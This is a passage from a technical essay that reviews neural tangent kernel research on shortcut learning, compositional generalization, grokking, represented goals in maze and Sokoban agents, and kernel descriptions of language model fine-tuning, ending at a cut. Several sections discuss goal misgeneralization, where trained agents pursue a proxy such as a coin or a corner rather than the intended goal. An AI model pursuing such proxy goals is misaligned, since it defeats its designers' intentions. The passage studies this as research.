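Neither regime is safer in itself, because the outcome depends on which cues reflect the intended goal. If the roles are reversed, so that the strong cue is an unintended proxy and the three weaker ones all reflect the intended goal, the lazy network does what the designer wanted and the feature-learning network does not.

Woodworth and colleagues show that the relative sizes of the initial weights affect the lazy solution but not the small-weight limit. With s = 1.1, doubling the initial weights on the coin changes the lazy output from −0.10 to +0.54, which reverses the choice, while the limiting output of the small-weight network stays at −1. A designer who knew which inputs carried the intended cue could therefore steer a lazy network through its architecture and initialization, which fix the kernel.

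### Shortcuts in both regimes

Researchers usually study this question in image classification, under the name of shortcut learning. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in most of the training data but not in general. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the landbirds in front of land. A classifier trained on it may learn to recognize the background instead of the bird.

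*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) analysed linear networks on grouped data in which most examples belong to groups that share the shortcut. The eigenfunctions that respond to the large groups have the largest eigenvalues, so training fits them first. They also dominate after training converges, but only if the examples vary within each group.

Their formula can be applied to two large groups with 47.5% of the data each and two small ones with 2.5% each, whose centres are perpendicular and of length 1. If the variance within groups is 0.1 in every direction, the trained network's output has magnitude 0.83 at the centre of a large group and 0.20 at the centre of a small one, while the labels have magnitude 1. If the variance is 0.001, the outputs have magnitudes 0.998 and 0.96. Large coefficients amplify the variation within groups, which adds error,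 and the closer fit to the labels only makes up for that error where there are many examples.

The formula describes the best linear function for the data, so it holds for any training that finds this function, lazy or not. In this setting the shortcut comes from the proportions of the training data. Lim and colleagues also show that the shortcut can persist under methods that penalize large margins (overconfident outputs), a remedy proposed in earlier work.

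They then computed, for a small convolutional ReLU network, which parts of an image each eigenfunction depends on. The eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues depended mostly on the background in Waterbirds, and on the patch in a set of handwritten digits with a small patch added in one corner. This is a step towards the lion-and-husky test envisioned in *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*. The eigenfunctions of an image kernel can be easier to interpret than sine waves, at least when the competing cues occupy different parts of the image.

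*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) uses an NTK analysis to separate how well a cue predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how easily a network can extract it. The paper proves that ReLU networks are biased towards available cues and that linear networks are not. The linear model in the two-cue example does show such a bias, but its cues never disagree in training, so the kernel alone determines which cue the model follows. When the cues disagree often enough to determine a single best linear fit, making a cue stronger shrinks its coefficient and leaves the predictions unchanged.

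Feature learning seems to make networks commit to easy cues sooner. In *Lazy vs hasty*, George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022) found that feature-learning networks give more weight to easy examples than lazy networks do, and learn examples more nearly in order of difficulty. This also held when a spurious correlation made some examples easy. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related result for a feature-learning network. The intended label is the exclusive-or of two inputs, so neither input predicts it alone, but a separate linear cue usually agrees with it. The network learns the linear cue first, and the amount of data that would be enough to learn the exclusive-or without that cue is no longer enough.

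Lazy networks, however, sometimes use only part of the usable information in their inputs instead of blending all of it. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) found that, in both regimes, a small set of input directions accounted for a trained network's predictions. This could not be seen from the first-layer weights of the lazy networks, which still spanned many directions, as random weights do. Yet a separate lazy network, trained only on the directions the first had ignored, reached high accuracy, so the first had left usable information unused even though its features were fixed.

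### Goals that depend on a combination

Some goals depend on how several parts of a situation fit together, for example "go to the object that matches the signal". In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) analyse how a fixed kernel handles such cases. In their analysis, each input consists of components, such as a shape and a colour, and the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. They prove that an infinitely wide random network preserves this property, so their results apply to kernel training of fully connected networks on such inputs.

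On a new input, the kernel's output is a sum of values, one for each of the input's components and one for each combination of them that occurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. When inputs have two components, a new pair has not occurred in training, so the output reduces to f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the components.

This rules out some goals. Suppose items A and C belong to one class and D and F to another, and the network must output a positive number for two items of the same class and a negative number otherwise. Suppose also that the pairs AC, DF, AF and DC are all absent from training. The correct outputs for AC and DF are positive, so their sum, f₁(A) + f₂(C) + f₁(D) + f₂(F), must be positive. The correct outputs for AF and DC are negative, but they add up to the same four terms, so the sum must also be negative. More training data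 on other pairs cannot remove this contradiction, although the kernel can fit every pair it trains on. The kernel can still learn a ranking, because it can judge which of two items is higher by learning a value for each item and subtracting.

When Lippl and Stachenfeld trained ReLU networks on the task with the two classes, the lazy networks failed on new pairs and the feature-learning ones succeeded. In the successful networks, each hidden neuron had identical weights for equivalent items, so a neuron that had learned to respond to AB and BC also responded to AC. The kernel limit mispredicts behaviour here because the behaviour depends on a feature that forms during training.

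Elsewhere, the kernel theory predicted the behaviour of feature-learning networks well, including their mistakes. In one task, a context cue tells the network which of two other components determines the answer. In the hardest version, the training data omit so many combinations that the context alone predicts the answer in two thirds of the training cases. On this version, each kernel generalized either perfectly or not at all, depending on the depth and nonlinearity of the corresponding network. The kernels that failed relied on the context and memorized the remaining cases. Feature-learning ReLU networks failed in the same way. When the task used images, convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers all scored above chance on the easier versions and below chance on the hardest.

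Lippl and Stachenfeld identify another error, which they call a memorization leak. If a network learns to add the values of two items, and every training pair contains the item with value zero, the kernel's answers for new pairs are too small by a constant factor, which is 0.67 for one typical kernel. The kernel fits part of each training answer using features specific to that pair, and that part does not carry over to new pairs. The image networks' answers were also too small, but the agreement with the theory is only qualitative, because the networks' kernels changed substantially during training and the theory did not predict the exact size of the error.

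*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) found a less absolute contrast in a task of judging whether two symbols are the same. Lazy networks could learn the task from statistical associations, but they needed a lot of data, and the difficulty depended on the input dimension. Feature-learning networks reached the best possible accuracy after training on enough different symbols.

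### Symbols absent from training

These failures are specific to particular kernels, and a different architecture can avoid some of them. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks in which the names of symbols should not matter. In the simplest task, a network learns to label AA and BB as +1 and AB and BA as −1, and must then label CC and CD.

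The kernel of a fully connected network depends on the number of positions at which two strings have the same symbol. Neither CC nor CD shares a symbol with any training string, so the kernel gives both the same similarities to the training strings. A transformer's attention layer compares the symbols within a string. As a result, in its kernel, CC is more similar to strings of one type than to strings of the other, whatever symbols they contain, and CD has a different pattern of similarities.

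Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a wide one-layer transformer generalizes to unseen symbols on any task of this family with numerical labels, given enough examples and enough different symbols. In the proof, training changes only the last layer. All the other weights keep their random initial values, so this is a fixed kernel that follows an abstract rule without learning features. The proof assumes a cosine nonlinearity for convenience. In practice, the transformer needs a lot of data for such simple tasks. Adding one parameter to each attention head to make symbols easier to compare reduced the amount of data needed by about a factor of ten.

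A wide transformer can still fail when it has to output a symbol it has never seen. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that as the vectors representing the symbols get longer, early training on copying some symbols stops improving how well the transformer copies others. Here too, adding one parameter per head corrects the failure.

*When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (2026) uses the same kind of kernel to study inputs with an added abstract description, as in some methods for improving reasoning. The description helps with new symbols only if it separates the underlying rules more than it disturbs the other similarities. So a fixed kernel can extend a goal like "go to the object that matches the signal" to objects that were not in the training data, but whether it does depends on comparisons the designer built into the architecture.

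### Learning values with a fixed kernel

These results all concern labelled data, but a CoinRun agent learns from rewards. Many reinforcement learning methods train a value function Q(x) to estimate the total future reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Here x is a pair made up of a situation and an action. In temporal-difference learning, the label for x is the reward r that follows it plus γ times the network's estimate for the next pair x′, so the labels change as the network learns.

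With a fixed kernel, the result is still a formula. If the estimates start at zero and training reaches a point where every estimate agrees with its label, then

Q(x) = Θ(x, X) · [Θ(X, X) − γ Θ(X′, X)]⁻¹ · R

where X lists the training pairs, X′ the pairs that followed them and R the rewards. With γ = 0 this is kernel regression on the immediate rewards. If every x′ is either a training pair itself or the end of an episode, the values at the training pairs are simply the discounted rewards, whatever the kernel. The kernel matters only for situations outside the training set, as it does with fixed labels.

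The two-cue calculation carries over. Let a be the value a situation would have if only the coin counted and b its value if only the end of the level counted, and let the input be (a, s·b). In training a = b. On new levels the lazy estimate is (a + s²b)/(1 + s²), while the minimum-L1 estimate is b alone if s is above 1. Now place the coin two steps before the end, with γ = 0.9 and s = 2:

| Position | a | b | Lazy estimate | Minimum-L1 estimate |
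|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the coin | 1 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| At the end wall, past the coin | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |

The lazy estimate is highest at the coin, even though the wall is the stronger cue, so an agent that followed it would prefer the coin. The other estimate is highest at the wall. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the critic's estimates tracked the wall and not the coin, which fits reliance on one cue better than a blend of both. This doesn't prove that the critic learned features, because a lazy critic would behave almost identically if its wall cue were much stronger.

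*Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) compares the two regimes for this kind of learning. Temporal-difference learning converges when the value function is linear in fixed features, but it can diverge when the features change, because the network is trained on labels that it produces itself. Cai and colleagues had earlier proved that very wide networks with the NTK scaling converge to the best available value function while their features stay at their initial values.

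Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for a two-layer network whose features change during training. They divide the sum over neurons by the width and multiply it by an output scale α that does not grow with the width. After training for a time T, the error is at most of order 1/T + 1/α, and the distribution of neurons has moved from its initial state by an amount of order 1/α². A smaller α therefore lets the features change more but weakens the guarantee. With the NTK scaling, this movement vanishes as the width grows.

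The theorem extends to Q-learning, in which the label uses the best next action, under an additional condition that Zhang and colleagues call strong. In both cases the data come from a fixed policy, unlike a CoinRun agent's data. The theorem's features are optimal only for the situations in the training data. If the coin is always at the wall in those situations, features that track the wall can satisfy the theorem just as well as features that track the coin.

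## How features and objectives form in networks that have been measured

Outside the lazy regime, a network's kernel changes during training. At any point, researchers can compute the empirical NTK, which is the kernel for the network's current parameters. Changes in the empirical NTK show which inputs the network has come to treat as similar.

### How the kernel changes

Most of the kernel's change comes early in training. Fort and colleagues followed image classifiers through 200 passes over the training data. The kernel changed quickly during the first few passes, then more slowly and at a steady rate. The same pattern appeared when they kept the learning rate constant, so a falling learning rate can't explain the slowdown.

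The researchers also copied partly trained networks and continued training each pair of copies with the data in different random orders. Copies made at the start of training ended up in separate regions of low loss, and networks with weights on the straight line between them had high error. Copies made after two or three passes through the data ended up in the same region, although they still disagreed about some test images. Chance differences in the order of the data therefore had the most influence on the final network while its kernel was changing fastest.

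The direction of the change depends on the labels. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, use a standard measure of how well a kernel suits its target:

A = (Y · Θ Y) / (‖Θ‖ ‖Y‖²)

Here Y is the list of labels, Θ is the table of kernel values on the training inputs, and ‖Θ‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A equals 1 when the similarity of any two inputs is proportional to the product of their labels. A is called kernel alignment, which is unrelated to aligning AI systems with human intentions.

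To see why training might increase it, Shan and Bordelon analyse a simplified model in which the features themselves change in whatever direction reduces the loss fastest. If the output starts at zero, the kernel ends at

Θ_∞ = Θ₀ + γ Y Yᵀ

where Θ₀ is the initial kernel, Y Yᵀ is the table of products of labels and γ sets how fast the features learn. Take two inputs whose initial kernel value is 0.5, with each input having a value of 1 with itself, and give them the labels 1 and −1. The initial kernel treats the two as similar, which is unhelpful, and A is 0.32. With γ = 1, their similarity falls to −0.5 and A rises to 0.86. The eigenvalue of the pattern that separates them rises from 0.5 to 2.5, so by the end the network fits that pattern five times as fast.

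Real networks behave in a broadly similar way. Shan and Bordelon trained a ReLU network to separate odd from even handwritten digits, and A rose substantially before levelling off. The network learned faster than it would have with its initial kernel, even with that kernel scaled up to the final kernel's size, so the kernel's shape had improved as well as its size. In a residual network trained on 100 CIFAR-10 images, dividing the output by a larger number, which amounts to using a smaller output scale α, made the kernel align faster and further.

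The kernel can also become different for each output, whereas in the NTK limit every output has the same kernel. Shan and Bordelon found what they call kernel specialization in a network they trained to recognize ten digits: each output's kernel became better aligned with its own digit than the other outputs' kernels did.

However, a high value of A doesn't show that a network has learned a concept, because the formula for Θ_∞ holds for any labels, including shuffled ones like those in Göring and colleagues' experiments.

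### Features that form before the loss falls

A network can finish learning its features before its output has changed noticeably. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, call this silent alignment. It requires small initial weights, and it is easiest to derive for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity:

f(x) = a · Wx

Suppose that the target is s(β · x), where β is a direction of length 1 and s is the strength of the signal, and that the inputs vary equally in all directions. Inputs rescaled to have this property are called whitened. While the output is close to zero, the error is almost exactly the label, so the weights change at the rates

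da/dt = s W β and dW/dt = s a βᵀ

Each layer's growth rate is proportional to the other layer, so both grow exponentially. W grows only along β, and after a time of about 1/s this part dominates the random initial weights. The kernel is then proportional to

x · x′ + (β · x)(β · x′)

The first term treats all directions alike. The second is learned, and it doubles the kernel's response along β.

The output is still tiny because it is the product of two small layers. If σ is the scale of the initial weights, the loss starts to fall noticeably only after a time proportional to log(s/σ²)/s. With s = 1, shrinking σ from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles this delay but does not change the time needed to learn the direction. With small enough initial weights, the network therefore learns the direction well before the loss falls noticeably.

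From then on, the kernel grows but keeps its shape. Because a constant factor cancels in the kernel regression formula, the trained network makes the same predictions as kernel regression with its final kernel, up to an error that vanishes as the initial weights shrink. The network is therefore a kernel machine that has learned features, since its kernel was learned from the data.

Atanasov and colleagues also observed this in networks with nonlinearities. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer on 1,000 whitened images of the digits 0 and 1. The kernel reached its final alignment around time 50, but the loss and the kernel's size only began to change around time 300. Regression with the final kernel closely reproduced the network's outputs on test images, while regression with the initial kernel did not. A residual network trained with Adam on 100 whitened CIFAR-10 images gave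 similar results.

Whitening the inputs matters a great deal here. If they vary more in some directions than in others, the first layer initially turns towards a direction skewed by that variation and has to turn again as the output grows, so the kernel is still changing shape while the loss falls. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the final kernel predicted the network less accurately as the researchers whitened the data less. Even without whitening, it still predicted the network much better than the initial kernel did.

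Ordinary images are not whitened, so a network trained on them may behave less neatly. Still, the experiments show that a network's representations can keep changing while its training loss is flat. Calling such a network a kernel machine doesn't let us predict anything in advance, because its final kernel is known only after training.

### Grokking

Features can also form very late. In grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022, a network fits its training data early but does badly on new inputs, then generalizes after much more training. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the network first fits the data almost as a fixed kernel would and learns useful features only later.

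Their main experiment uses a target that a kernel finds hard, y = ½(β · x)², where β is a fixed direction. The inputs are Gaussian and vary equally in all D directions. The network is

f(x) = (α/N) · Σᵢ φ(wᵢ · x), with φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

where N is the number of neurons, α is the output scale and ε controls how strongly each neuron responds to squares. Only the weights wᵢ train. The initial kernel strongly favours linear functions and needs on the order of D² examples to learn the quadratic target, far more than a network that turns its weights towards β.

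With the right amount of data, training has two stages. The network first fits the training examples with linear functions, which lowers the training loss but raises the test loss because the target has no linear part. After about 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the data, the weights begin to line up with β and the linear parts of the neurons start to cancel, so the test loss falls. The researchers used plain gradient descent without weight decay, a penalty that continually shrinks the weights.

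Grokking requires an intermediate amount of data. With 50 examples the network never generalized, with 120 it grokked, and with 500 the training and test losses fell together. The target also has to match the initial kernel poorly, but not too poorly. In a separate test on random inputs, Kumar and colleagues used eigenvectors of the initial kernel as the labels. The network generalized immediately on the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, grokked on the 70th, and failed on the 100th.

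Changing α alone changed the length of the delay. A larger α kept the network in the lazy regime for longer, and a small enough α removed the delay. In the quadratic task, networks whose initial kernel was less suited to the target also ended with a lower test loss, because they could not do well without learning new features.

### A rival account of grokking

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the late jump to competition between two circuits, which are parts of the network that each carry out a particular computation. One memorizes the training examples and the other implements the general rule. The general circuit takes longer to learn but is more efficient, meaning it produces larger outputs for the same total size of weights. Weight decay therefore favours it in the long run.

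In this account, memorization becomes less efficient as the number of examples grows, while the efficiency of the general rule stays the same, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues confirmed four new predictions of their theory. Near the critical size, some networks improved late and reached only partial test accuracy. Others fell from perfect test accuracy back to low accuracy, which the researchers call ungrokking.

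Kumar and colleagues' experiments contradict the claim that efficiency is necessary. In one, a network with 100 hidden neurons learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the 529 possible pairs of numbers. It grokked without weight decay, and the total size of its weights increased during training. The quadratic task gave the same result. However, a move out of the lazy regime does not easily explain ungrokking on its own, because the network has already learned the features that generalize and then stops using them.

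The two mechanisms can also act together. Kumar and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment in which a small transformer with weight decay learned modular addition, and found that the output scale and weight decay had opposite effects:

| Output scale α | Weight decay | Delay before generalizing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Long |
| 0.5 | 5 | None |
| 1.4 | 5 | Long |

Kumar and colleagues argue that weight decay pushes the network out of the lazy regime by forcing the kernel to change, while a larger α keeps the network in that regime. But the transformer departed from its linearization early in training and still grokked. They conclude that the move from lazy training to feature learning is sufficient for delayed generalization but not necessary.

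Later theory supports a combined account in some settings. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyses a fast phase in which the network approaches the lazy solution, followed by a slow drift towards the feature-learning solution. It interprets weight decay as starting or speeding up the drift. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) attributes grokking to poor initialization, which smaller initial weights or larger labels can correct. The causal role of weight size remains unclear, according to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025).

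On either account, a network's behaviour on new inputs can change completely while its behaviour on the training data stays the same. A test of generalization partway through training may therefore fail to predict how the final network generalizes.

### Reading features from the trained kernel

Modular addition is useful for studying features because researchers know which ones a trained network uses. In addition modulo 29, the sum starts again from zero when it reaches 29, so waves that repeat every 29 steps suit the task. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) tested whether the eigenvectors of a trained network's kernel pick out these waves.

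The network had one hidden layer of 512 neurons and trained on 70% of the 841 pairs of numbers. Its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose from 0% to 100% between the 75th and 100th passes through the data. After training, the largest eigenvalues of its kernel formed two distinct blocks of 56. Lin compared the eigenvectors in each block with families of 28 waves, using a score on which 28 is a perfect match and random vectors score about 1.8. The first block scored 27.54 for waves in the first number and also matched waves in the second. The second block scored 26.53 for waves in the sum of the two numbers and also contained waves in their difference.

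The first block was present at initialization because, under the initial kernel, pairs that share a number are similar, and the resulting symmetry produces waves in each number separately. Only the second block had to form during training. Its match with waves in the sum was weak at first and increased throughout training, fastest around the time the network began to generalize.

The NTK limit could not have produced this second block. For a network of this kind, the limiting kernel depends only on which numbers two pairs share, not on their sums. There are 28 · 28 = 784 independent patterns that depend on both numbers together. By symmetry, the limiting kernel gives all of them the same eigenvalue, so it does not favor the 28 that are waves in the sum.

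The same kernel would also fail on pairs left out of training. Lippl and Stachenfeld's result implies that its output for a new pair is a value for the first number plus a value for the second. If the new pair is 2 and 3, every training pair with 2 first or 3 second has a sum other than 5, so they all lower the score for 5. The kernel therefore tends to give the correct answer one of the lowest scores. This is consistent with the 0% accuracy before grokking, which is worse than guessing, although Lin stresses that the network was not in the lazy regime.

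A kernel computed after training can contain the missing features because it uses the trained network's gradients. The part of the kernel that comes from the output weights is the inner product of the hidden values at two inputs. If training has produced neurons that respond to the sum, inputs with the same sum have similar hidden values, and the kernel treats them as similar. Training cannot produce such neurons in the neural tangent kernel limit, because the hidden values don't change.

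A small transformer like the one in Lin's experiment uses only a few wave frequencies, which vary with the random initialization. In the run Lin analysed, the network used two, and the leading eigenvectors of the kernel for its output layer matched the waves in the sum at those frequencies with a score of 3.97 out of 4. The limiting kernel is the same for every initialization, so its leading eigenvectors could not have tracked frequencies that vary from one run to the next.

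Lin also applied the method to Gemma-3-270M, a pretrained language model with 18 layers, using 1,024 short passages from a collection of simple stories. Each passage had grammatical labels for the word the model predicted next, such as whether it was a noun or a plural. For each label, Lin used half the passages to choose the best match among the top 25 kernel directions in every layer, then tested it on the other half. Lin compared this method with PCA on the model's hidden values.

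The kernel directions did better than PCA on 13 of the 14 labels. A direction's score is the probability that it ranks a random passage with the label above a random passage without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The kernel directions scored 0.994 for nouns and 0.799 for plurals, compared with 0.964 and 0.718 for PCA. PCA did slightly better on the remaining label, third person.

These labels describe the word the model is about to produce, so a direction that matches them may reflect the output more than an intermediate concept. Lin also notes that the results are correlational, because the study did not alter a direction and check whether the model's behaviour changed. Finding an internal variable that determines actions requires such a test.

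### Evidence of represented goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) is the clearest attempt to find and move an agent's goal. It studies a convolutional agent from Langosco and colleagues' work on goal misgeneralization. In training, the agent had to reach a piece of cheese that was always in a five-by-five region at the top right of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right, depending on the maze.

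Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that tracked the location of the cheese. Without changing the maze, they then wrote a different location into these channels or copied in values from a run with the cheese somewhere else. This could make the agent head for the new location, but it gave them only partial control over the agent. They concluded that the network represented the goal redundantly.

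This comes close to the definition of a represented goal, since later computation uses the variable to choose a destination. The agent moves towards the edited location, which is stronger evidence than a change in its actions alone. Writing a false wall into the network might also change the agent's route, even though a wall is not a goal. However, the channels represent only one of the two outcomes that the agent pursues.

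Mini and colleagues studied a network that had already finished training, so their results cannot show whether feature learning created these channels. The cheese is yellow, and a convolutional network applies the same filters to every part of an image, so a random filter that happened to respond to yellow would track the cheese before any training. Training must still have connected that information to the agent's actions, but this might not have required new features.

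There is better evidence about how plans form. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studies an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict from the agent's internal state the direction from which it would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Together these predictions formed a map of the agent's intended moves. The researchers then used the same classifiers to alter the plan, and the agent usually followed the altered version.

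During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation before it moved, as expected if it used that time to plan. This timing shows that training produced the planning ability, but not whether the kernel changed at the same time or whether a lazier version of the agent would have failed to develop plans.

The link from feature learning to represented goals is still an inference. The kernel studies showed features forming in classifiers, arithmetic networks and other networks with fixed training targets, but did not involve agents. The maze and Sokoban studies found variables that guide agents' actions, without measuring the kernel or varying how lazy the training was. A direct test would train the same maze agent at several output scales, recompute its kernel during training and repeat the edits at each stage. If the lazy agents reached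 the cheese but had no variable that could redirect them, feature learning would be necessary for the represented goal in that task. If the edits worked equally well on the lazy agents, an internal target could exist without feature learning.

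## Fine-tuning, where a kernel description may hold

A language model forms most of its features during pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune it into an assistant by training it further on example answers, comparisons between answers, or rewards. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that language model fine-tuning is nearly linear in the parameters. If so, a fixed kernel could describe the stage in which developers try to give a model its goals, though it can't describe how the model's concepts formed.

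### Expanding around pretrained weights

The linear approximation can start from any parameters, not only random ones. Around the pretrained parameters θ_P, it is

f_lin(x) = f_P(x) + g_P(x) · (θ − θ_P)

where f_P and g_P are the pretrained network's output and gradient. The kernel is g_P(x) · g_P(x′), the empirical NTK at the end of pretraining. It stays fixed while the linearized network trains, but it comes from a network that has already learned features, which is why Lin could find directions for nouns and plurals in Gemma's kernel.

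In the NTK limit with random initial weights, pretraining changes only the starting function. In Atanasov and colleagues' linear network, it can also change how much a correction on one input affects the output on another. The network's kernel is x · x′ + c (β · x)(β · x′), where c is the strength of the learned part. Suppose two inputs of length 1 share a component of 0.5 along β and are otherwise orthogonal. Without pretraining, c is 0, and the kernel value is 1 for each input with itself and 0.25 between the two. If pretraining has raised c to 12, these values are 4 and 3.25. Fitting a new label on one input then moves the other input's output by 81% as much, compared with 25% without pretraining.

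There is also reason to expect fine-tuning to be lazy. By Chizat and colleagues' criterion, training is lazy when a quantity κ is small, and κ is proportional to the distance between the initial outputs and the labels. A pretrained model that almost solves a task starts close to the labels, so its parameters need to move only a little.

### Kernel regression compared with fine-tuning

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this idea on RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model trained to fill in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For each task, they drew five random training sets with 16 or 64 examples per class.

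Malladi and colleagues' theory depends on the prompt. Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer for the task. To classify a review as positive or negative, prompt-based fine-tuning adds words such as "It was" and a blank after the review, then compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. The task then resembles pretraining, so a good model should already be close to the right answer. They call a task natural if the initial error signal shrinks to zero as the pretrained model becomes infinitely wide. They prove that prompt-based fine-tuning on a natural task is linear in this limit, with gradients that stay fixed. A randomly initialized output layer doesn't meet this condition because its error signal doesn't vanish, however wide the pretrained model is.

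With 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent, the average test accuracies on six of the tasks were:

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Film reviews (MR) | 85.6% | 86.4% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 68.9% | 66.5% |
| Entailment, contradiction or neither (MNLI) | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Entailment, contradiction or neither (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
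| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Malladi and colleagues report that kernel regression was comparable to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. It came within 10% of fine-tuning's accuracy on 10 tasks with both amounts of data. Without a prompt, the gap between the two methods was up to 16 percentage points on tasks where it was only 3 points with one.

A good kernel score shows that the pretrained gradients contain enough information for the task, but not that the network trained lazily. Malladi and colleagues therefore checked whether the linearized network reproduced the gains from fine-tuning and whether the kernel changed. Eight of the 14 tasks passed consistently, but the thresholds were lenient. The linearized network had to recover only half of the improvement, and the relative distance between the kernels before and after fine-tuning could be almost 2. The two-neuron network's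 kernel nearly doubled in a single step, a relative change of about 1, so it would probably have passed the second test. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and advise readers to look at the underlying measurements.

The kernel description consistently failed on five tasks, and Malladi and colleagues blame the prompts. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, which barely indicates that the model should name the type of question. In MNLI and SNLI, putting "Maybe" between the two sentences made the text ungrammatical. But poor performance before fine-tuning doesn't explain every result. The pretrained model was already much better than chance on MNLI and SNLI, where kernel regression did badly, and close to chance on RTE, where kernel regression did well. Malladi and colleagues say these results suggest a deeper mystery about such tasks.

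These experiments used a small model and a few dozen examples per class, whereas training an assistant takes far more data and many more steps. The theory for Adam also covers only early training, because it replaces each gradient with its sign, which approximates Adam's first steps.

### Near-linearity is not automatic

In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier work for assuming that fine-tuned models stay near their linearizations. They add a penalty of strength λ on the squared distance from the pretrained parameters. With this penalty, their bound on how far the parameters move levels off instead of growing in proportion to training time.

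They tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. One task was judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA), and the other was classifying film reviews (SST-2). The gap in the table is the distance between the outputs of the fine-tuned and linearized models:

| Penalty λ | Gap, CoLA | Accuracy, CoLA | Gap, SST-2 | Accuracy, SST-2 |
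|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 79.7% | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.28 | 80.2% | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 1.27 | 80.2% | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 1.12 | 79.6% | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty brings the two models closer with little loss of accuracy, unless the penalty is very strong. The CoLA results fit this conclusion fairly well. On SST-2, weak penalties widened the gap even though they kept the parameters closer to their starting values, so how far the parameters move is an imperfect guide to linearity.

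The kernel can still be useful before training starts. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue on 32 examples, after adding a small constant to both. When they trained the first and last layers, this ratio ranked four tasks in the same order as their evaluation losses after fine-tuning. It was less reliable for comparing choices of which parameters to train. Four tasks is also a small sample, and the kernel predicted how well the model would do on each task, not how it would behave elsewhere.

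### One step of fine-tuning

A kernel can also describe a single training step, which requires much weaker assumptions. For one step with learning rate η on a single input x with label y, the training equation gives the approximate change in the output at another input x′:

Δf(x′) ≈ −η · Θ(x′, x) · (f(x) − y)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the output on the training prompt is 0.5 too low. If another prompt has a kernel value of 8 with the training prompt, its output rises by 0.1 · 8 · 0.5 = 0.4. If the kernel value is 1, the output rises by 0.05. The correction has eight times the effect in the first case, whether or not anyone intended it to affect other prompts.

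Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, extend this analysis to language models. At each position, a model gives every token (a word or part of a word) a score called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Write π(x′) for the list of probabilities after prompt x′. One step on prompt x with correct next token y changes their logarithms by

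Δ log π(x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

The formula follows from the chain rule:

- G is the slope of the loss with respect to the logits at x. For cross-entropy, it is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for y. It is close to zero if the model already expected y.
- K is the empirical NTK for the two prompts. It is a table with a row and a column for every token, and it converts a push on each logit at x into changes in the logits at x′.
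- A subtracts the probability-weighted average of those changes from each of them. This is necessary because probabilities must add up to 1, so raising every logit equally would change nothing.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls the three factors the prediction gap, similarity and normalization. The formula leaves out terms of order η². Each token in a full answer depends on the tokens before it, so the effects have to be added up across positions. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on how to stop models from refusing harmless requests, avoids this by analysing only the first token.

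The formula uses the kernel at the current step, so it holds for any smooth network if the step is small enough, even if the kernel changes completely over a training run. Simon and colleagues cite Ren and Sutherland together with Malladi and colleagues as evidence of near-linear fine-tuning, but the formula alone doesn't support that claim. Adding up many steps with one fixed kernel requires the kernel to stay stable. Ren reports that it was relatively stable during training on handwritten digits, a far simpler case than training an assistant.

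### Preference training

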